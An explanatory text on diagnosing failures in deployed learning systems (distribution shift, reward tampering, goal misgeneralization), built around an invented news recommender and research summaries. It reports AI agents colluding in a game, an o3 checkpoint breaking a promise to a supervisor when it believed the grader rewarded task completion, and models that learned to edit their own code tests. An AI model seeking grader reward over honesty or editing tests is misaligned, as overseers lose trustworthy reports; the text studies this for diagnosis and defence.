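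The reward had also changed. GRPO training gave a bonus of 0.5 for using the tool, while the later environment penalized tool use by 0.5 more than direct reasoning. Whether observed reward still tracked intended reward depends on which of these the designers wanted. If they wanted the tool use that the training bonus encouraged, deployment trained the agent to disobey, but if the later penalties reflected their intent, the agent learned something true about easy problems and applied it too widely.

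In another experiment, eight agents played a game in which each chose whether to collude. If enough of them did, every colluder's capital grew by 20%; otherwise, the colluders lost 20%. Agents that abstained kept what they had either way. Han and colleagues had trained some of the agents not to collude. When four colluders were enough, training with DPO reduced the initial collusion rate from 76.8% to 57.1%, and training with GRPO reduced it to 35.7%.

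All the agents could see what the others had done and how it had turned out. Over three rounds, collusion increased when success required two or four colluders and declined, often almost to zero, when it required six or eight. In one group of GRPO-trained agents that needed four colluders, five colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third.

None of these agents tampered with the payoffs. The game rewarded behaviour that their training had discouraged, so the observed reward conflicted with the intended reward from the start. A group's early results then determined whether its members discovered that the game rewarded collusion.

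Trained behavior can persist as agents gain experience. In one bargaining experiment, agents negotiated over six rounds, with some instructed to raise a number and others to lower it. Agents in a small minority were especially likely to abandon their role. GPT-4.1-mini agents and Qwen3-4B agents without role training broke their instructions more often as the rounds went on, but violations stayed low throughout among agents trained for their roles with DPO.

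In the collusion game, whether the learner caused the shift depends on what counts as the learner. If the learner is a company that deployed all eight agents, the shift is self-induced. If it is a single agent, the change in the other seven is largely exogenous, since most of it might have happened without that agent. The exception is an agent whose choice decides whether the group reaches the threshold. When four colluders are needed and exactly four collude, any one of them could have made the group fail by not colluding, which would have changed the evidence that every agent learned from in the next round.

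## Diagnosing the failure and choosing the remedy

When the news site launched its recommender, the log recorded clicks on 60% of the stories it put at the top. Three months later the figure is 72%, but readers' average satisfaction in the site's survey has fallen from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. (All numbers about the site, here and below, are invented.) The recommender may have become better at predicting clicks, driven away unpredictable readers or learned to produce false clicks. It may be promoting stories that readers click and then regret. Or readers may have changed for reasons unrelated to the site.

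Four checks can narrow down the cause of the failure. The site had 1,000 readers at launch. It now has 800, who each visit once a day, and the log records 576 clicks a day.

### Recompute the reward from protected records

The site's server keeps its own record of every article it sends out, in storage the recommender can't alter. According to that record, readers opened 540 top stories a day, so 36 of each day's logged clicks never happened. The real click rate is 540/800, or 67.5%. False clicks therefore explain 4.5 points of the 12-point rise.

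If the two records had matched, the editor could have ruled out a fault between the server and the log, but not an earlier one. For example, a page layout might make a reader's browser request an article whenever they scroll past it, and the server would then record a false click too.

A mismatch doesn't show what caused it. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) discusses a model that predicts which customers of a music-streaming service will cancel. Recorded activity drops when customers listen less, but also when a fault in the data pipeline fails to match customers to their listening records and fills in zeros. The model receives similar inputs either way, but a real drop in listening may call for retraining, while the fault calls for repairing the pipeline.

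On the news site, the editor can compare false clicks across page layouts. If nearly all of them come from one layout, and training has raised that layout's share of visits from 10% to 60%, the false clicks are probably increasing the recommender's reward. If every layout produces them at the same rate, an ordinary logging fault is more likely.

### Compare with readers the recommender never served

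At launch, the site picked another 200 readers at random and has shown them the newest story first ever since. Of these, 190 (95%) still visit, compared with 80% of the 1,000 readers who get recommendations. If those 1,000 had also stayed at a rate of 95%, 950 of them would remain. The recommender therefore accounts for about 150 of the 200 departures, with a margin of error of about 40. If the two groups had stayed at equal rates, that would have ruled out a large effect on who stays.

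Platforms can run this check at scale. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) used a randomized control group of nearly two million daily active accounts whose feeds had no algorithmic personalization.

The untouched group has to start early, because some effects outlast the algorithm that caused them. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching the algorithm on raised engagement and made political opinions more conservative, but switching it off had no comparable effect. Users had begun following conservative activists under the algorithm, and they kept following them after it was switched off. As Scimex notes in *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*, earlier switch-off experiments couldn't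 show what previous exposure had done. If the news site created its first untouched group only now, it could similarly miss changes that had already happened.

*Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan and Lin, 2023) shows that the comparison can also be biased if the two recommenders share training data, because they then affect each other's results. On the news site, a recommender that also learned from the 200 untouched readers might look less harmful than it would on its own. Separating the data reduces this bias but leaves each system with less to learn from.

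Both groups also need the same definition of success. *Incremental Recommendation via Causal Models* (2026) describes a service that credits a recommendation only if the user streams the item within minutes or hours, but gives users who never saw the recommendation two days to find the item themselves. Suppose 8% of users who saw the recommendation and 12% of those who didn't stream the item within their respective time limits. Comparing these figures would suggest that recommendations make people less likely to stream the item, when the second group had more time.

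Some effects don't appear in comparisons of individuals. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on users' hostility towards the other political side. But *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) finds that a chronological feed consistently reduces the segregation of a debate into separate camps, an effect visible only in the network as a whole. On the news site, journalists who notice what the recommender promotes might write angrier stories for everyone, including the 200 untouched readers.

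### Score a saved model on saved and current readers

The site still has the version of the recommender it launched with, which got real clicks on 60% of visits at launch. The editor now uses that version for a random tenth of visits for a month, about 2,400 visits, and counts clicks from the server's record. It gets clicks on 67.5% of them, the same rate as the current version.

So the remaining 7.5 points came from a change in the readers, and three months of training have not improved the predictions. If the saved version had still scored 60% on today's readers, the improvement would have come from the newer model.

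Splitting the visits by type of reader shows that the 600 readers with steady habits still click 80% of the time and the 200 remaining readers with changeable tastes still click 30% of the time, which gives 480 + 60 = 540 clicks. The mix of readers changed while each type's click rate stayed the same, so this is covariate shift. The result would look the same if a rival site had drawn the missing readers away, so only the randomized group can show that the recommender was mostly responsible.

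Testing the current version on the readers from launch is harder, because the old log records only how they reacted to the stories the saved version showed them.

Some outcomes, such as cancelled subscriptions, take months to observe. In the meantime, a team can estimate current performance by adjusting old cases whose outcomes it knows, but this depends on correctly diagnosing what changed. In the streaming example, Leest and colleagues estimated the model's F1 score, a measure of classification quality from 0 to 1. One standard method assumes that the population changed, and another assumes that only the recording of the data changed.

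| What really happened | Error if one assumes no change | Error if one assumes the population changed | Error if one assumes the recording changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A fault zeroed half of the activity records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

When its assumption was wrong, each method did worse than assuming that nothing had changed. Leest and colleagues therefore reproduce each known recording fault in the old cases and separately reweight those cases to match the current population. This generally improved the estimates in their experiments, which used real datasets with simulated faults. The approach works only if engineers have identified the faults and some of the data are still comparable with the old data.

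### Test the policy in distinguishing situations

The editor collects 100 visits in which a reader asked for one topic but the most enraging story available was about another. The recommender leads with the enraging story in 70 of them, and readers click it only 20 times. It still reliably finds outrage even where outrage brings little reward, which suggests a misgeneralized goal.

Other results would have pointed to a different cause. If readers had clicked 60 of the 70 stories and later regretted it, the reward would have been at fault, because it counts regretted clicks as successes. If the choices had followed no pattern, the recommender would have lost its competence. If it had nearly always led with the requested topic, the editor could have ruled out "show outrage" as its main goal, but not another goal such as "show short articles", which these visits didn't test.

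The test can't establish that the training feedback was correct, which goal misgeneralization requires. The site already knows that its log contains false clicks. If those came mostly from enraging stories, the recommender may have learned what the log rewarded. The test also has to run long enough for situations to arise in which the intended and learned goals lead to different behavior. In Monster Gridworld, the preference for useless shields showed only after the agent had destroyed the monsters.

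None of the four checks shows whether the recommender exploited the readers' departure or caused it incidentally. Its click rate rises in both cases. To find out, the site could train some versions with selection on the monthly click rate, which can reveal the incentive, and others without it. If the selected versions drive away more readers than equally accurate versions trained without selection, the incentive is probably contributing. The experiment would take months, and the site would knowingly expose readers to a system that might drive them away.

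### What changed, and when

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* offers a more systematic way to describe a change. It separates which part of the interaction changed from when it changed. One step of interaction consists of a state s, an observation o, an action a, a next state s′ and a reward r, and its probability is a product of five factors:

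p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) × p(o given s) × p(a given s, o) × p(s′ given s, a) × p(r given s, a, s′)

The factors correspond, in order, to the taxonomy's five components: starting state, observation, policy execution, dynamics and reward. A component can change between training and deployment, while the agent is still learning from interaction, or both. An election between training and launch tests how well a fixed recommender copes with users' new interests. If the election happens while the recommender is still learning, it also tests how quickly the recommender recovers.

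The distinction matters because success with one kind of change is weak evidence of success with another. In the paper's experiment, agents learned to reach a target on a 30-by-30 grid with ten obstacles, and one component changed after 250 of 400 episodes. Each agent was scored from 0 to 1 on its performance before and after the change and how quickly it recovered. When the obstacles began to move, the DQN algorithm scored 0.84 and PPO scored 0.39. When the agent's view shifted by one cell in each direction, PPO scored 0.73 and DQN scored 0.53. These scores are averages of only five runs and varied widely between them.

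The experimenters knew which component they had changed. The taxonomy can't identify an unknown source from its effects, and the paper shows why this is hard with an example. An agent starts on the left 70% of the time, and its camera shows the correct side. Later it starts on the left only 30% of the time, but the camera image is mirrored, so it still sees "left" 70% of the time. The agent's observations don't reveal that the starting state and the camera have changed until it moves. Changes can also cancel out in a click log, for instance if real clicks fall from 60% to 55% of visits while false clicks rise from 0% to 5%.

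The taxonomy also defines shift more narrowly than research on self-induced shift does. A change counts only if one of the five components starts to work differently, so new data that result from an agent's learning don't count. Suppose readers have always tended to leave when they see inflammatory stories, and the recommender learns to show more of them. If the whole interaction is one episode, the readers' departure isn't a shift under the taxonomy, because the environment still follows the same rule. If each visit is a separate episode, however, the readers who arrive are part of the starting state, and the change in their distribution is a shift. A team that uses the taxonomy should therefore record where an episode begins and, separately, whether the learner caused the change.

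### Testing whether a model follows its grader

Situations that ordinarily distinguish one failure from another may not do so with a language model that anticipates how its developers will score it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes is rewarded by its grader, the process that scores its outputs. If the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that follows the developers' intentions.

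Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, separate the two by changing the model's beliefs. They write a description of a fictional world in which the grader prefers one option and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. A language model expands this into thousands of documents, including memos and news articles, and the researchers train a copy of the model under study on them. They train another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Both copies then do the same tasks. For an option f, the measure is

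gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f) − (rate of f when the grader prefers the opposite).

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. For most comparisons, the researchers convert the rates to log-odds so that gaps remain comparable when a rate is close to 0% or 100%. The documents describe only what each party prefers, never how AI systems behave, so the model can't learn the behaviour by imitation.

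The two parties' preferences must conflict because models generalize from one party's preferences to another's. In an early version, the documents said only that EU law preferred a certain Python coding style. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership concluded that they must endorse EU law, and adopted the style. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise a test.

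The method was checked on three models trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. The test identified the correct party in nearly every comparison. The exception was the model trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

They then studied versions saved during one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model, without safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needs to finish the work. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

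The late version had broken its promise at nearly the same high rate before it learned from any of the documents. The belief that the grader wanted tasks finished therefore barely increased dishonesty, while the opposite belief nearly eliminated it. This suggests that the late version's honesty could depend on expecting a reward for it.

The gap measured by this method also widened after training known to reward cheating. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, supplied versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 that had learned to edit the tests for their own code. In short programming tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15.

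A small gap is hard to interpret because it could mean that the intervention was weak. Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to find documents that worked, and models didn't always recall the implanted beliefs during a task. Training on the documents might also change a model in unintended ways. The evidence of growth during training comes from a single run and mostly from short tasks, and a more capable model might notice that its beliefs had been altered. The test also doesn't show whether a model became reward-seeking despite correct training rewards or because some of those rewards reinforced cheating.

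### Matching remedies to failures

| Remedy | Exogenous shift | Self-induced shift | Reward tampering | Goal misgeneralization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain on recent data | Usually suitable | Can entrench the shift | Can teach the model to tamper more | Helps only if the data include distinguishing situations |
| Protect the reward process | Doesn't restore accuracy | Doesn't stop real changes in who visits | Suitable | No help, because the rewards were already correct |
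| Train myopically | No help | Reduces the incentive, but not accidental effects | Reduces tampering that pays off later, but not one-step tricks | No help |
| Train in distinguishing situations | Helps if they resemble the new conditions | Doesn't remove the incentive | Can reinforce tampering if the rewards are false | Suitable if the rewards are correct |

Retraining does the most damage when the team mistakes a self-induced shift for an exogenous one. Suppose the site shows every reader the same front page. Of the original readers, 600 have steady habits and click a calm page 80% of the time and an inflammatory one 90% of the time. The other 400 have changeable tastes and click the calm page 50% of the time and the inflammatory one 25% of the time. The calm page gets 480 + 200 = 680 clicks and the inflammatory one gets 540 + 100 = 640, so a model trained on these readers picks the calm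 page.

After a period of inflammatory pages, 200 of the changeable readers have left. The calm page would now get 480 + 100 = 580 clicks and the inflammatory one 540 + 50 = 590. A model retrained on current readers fits the recent data correctly, but those data leave out the readers it has already harmed. It therefore picks the inflammatory page, which drives away more of the readers who would have favoured the calm one.

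Retraining on the corrupted log causes a different problem. It counts each false click as a success for the layout that produced it, so the new model will use that layout more often.

A model can also get better at handling a shift without causing any less of it. *Causal Representation Learning for Generalisable Recommendation* (2026) presents a way to train recommenders on features that should keep predicting clicks when the system's own choices have skewed the data. A recommender trained this way matched an ordinary model of the same size on familiar data and beat it on unfamiliar data. The method needs no randomized data, but it assumes that the recorded features capture whatever influenced both the system's choices and the users' responses. Even if that assumption holds, predicting accurately for the remaining readers doesn't bring back those who left.

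Protecting the reward process removes only the 36 false clicks. The click rate is still 67.5%, higher than at launch, because the readers who rarely clicked have gone. Even a secure count of clicks per visit rewards the site for losing them, so the site would have to change what it counts. Dividing the 540 real clicks by the 1,000 original readers gives 54%, which is lower than at launch and counts each departure as a loss. This figure also penalizes the recommender for the 50 or so readers who would have left anyway, so the site should compare it with the same figure for the randomized group.

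Myopic training changes how far into the future a system's rewards count, but not which goal the system infers from them. The outrage recommender already chooses a story for one visit at a time, so removing any weight on later visits wouldn't change its choice. Context swapping wouldn't help either, because moving the recommender to different readers gives it no evidence that they want something else.

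More varied training can make a flawed reward more damaging, because it teaches the model more clearly what earns reward. Suppose misleading headlines earn clicks that readers regret. A recommender trained only on politics might learn to promote misleading political headlines. If the site adds sport, health and finance to the training data and still rewards every click, the recommender will learn to promote misleading headlines on those subjects too.

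More varied training situations may not remove reward-seeking, even if the grader is right. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that correctly predicts the grader will also earn full reward in the added situations, so the reward gives it no pressure to change. Supervising each step of an agent's work may not solve the problem either. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, note that the evidence for this method comes mostly from mathematics, where a supervisor can check each step. That evidence doesn't show that the method detects an agent that pursues the wrong objective throughout a long task.

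### What to do when the diagnosis is uncertain

Teams should generally start with steps that preserve evidence and are easy to undo.

1. **Pause automatic retraining and save the evidence.** The site should keep copies of the model, the logs and a sample of current visits. If the world really has changed, the recommender will become more outdated during the pause. With an agent that could do serious damage, the team should also restrict its access to other systems straight away, at the cost of whatever useful work it was doing.

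2. **Recompute the reward.** This takes some engineering time and doesn't affect readers. It's possible only if the site has already paid to store raw records, which also creates a privacy risk.

3. **Trace recent changes.** Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps*, propose finding the responsible subsystem, then the faulty component within it, and looking for an outside cause only after that. They include the system's own actions among the possible causes and allow "cannot determine" as an answer. Someone has to draw the map of causes and keep it up to date, and the paper proposes the method without evaluating it.

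4. **Test the policy and the saved model.** Staff can begin with distinguishing situations that no reader sees. Running the saved model on a tenth of visits gives some readers older recommendations for a month. Testing a language model's beliefs about its grader costs far more. Højmark and colleagues trained 36 copies of each saved version of o3 for their main comparison.

5. **Use the randomized group.** If one already exists, the site should look at it immediately. A new group needs weeks or months and may bring in fewer clicks. Where withholding or altering predictions could hurt someone, as in a hospital, the team may have to accept a less certain diagnosis.

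If the team has to act before it finishes the diagnosis, it should look for a step that is acceptable under every explanation it hasn't ruled out. The news site could restore the saved recommender for everyone. Both versions get the same number of real clicks, so the site would lose little by switching, and the switch might slow the departures and reduce the false clicks. It would be a poor choice if readers' interests had changed since launch, and it wouldn't bring back the readers who have already left.

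When several failures occur together, the site should fix the reward process first, because every later round of training depends on it. Atinafu and Cohen found that taking the score from protected code makes runs slower. Next, the site should correct what it counts, so that losing readers no longer looks like success. This will probably lower the reported click rate, which managers may find hard to accept.

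The site can then reduce any remaining incentive to change its readers. Path-specific training adds little computing time, but the site would need a model of how readers change. Preference penalties also need such a model, and they can reduce engagement considerably. After that, the site can add distinguishing situations to the training data. Staff would have to think of these situations, and readers would have to say what they wanted.

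The site should resume retraining on recent data only after that, starting with a small share of readers and keeping the randomized group in place. Ideally, it would repeat the relevant checks after each repair. Making all four repairs at once would be faster than taking a month for each, but if satisfaction then recovered, the site wouldn't know which repairs it could safely drop.
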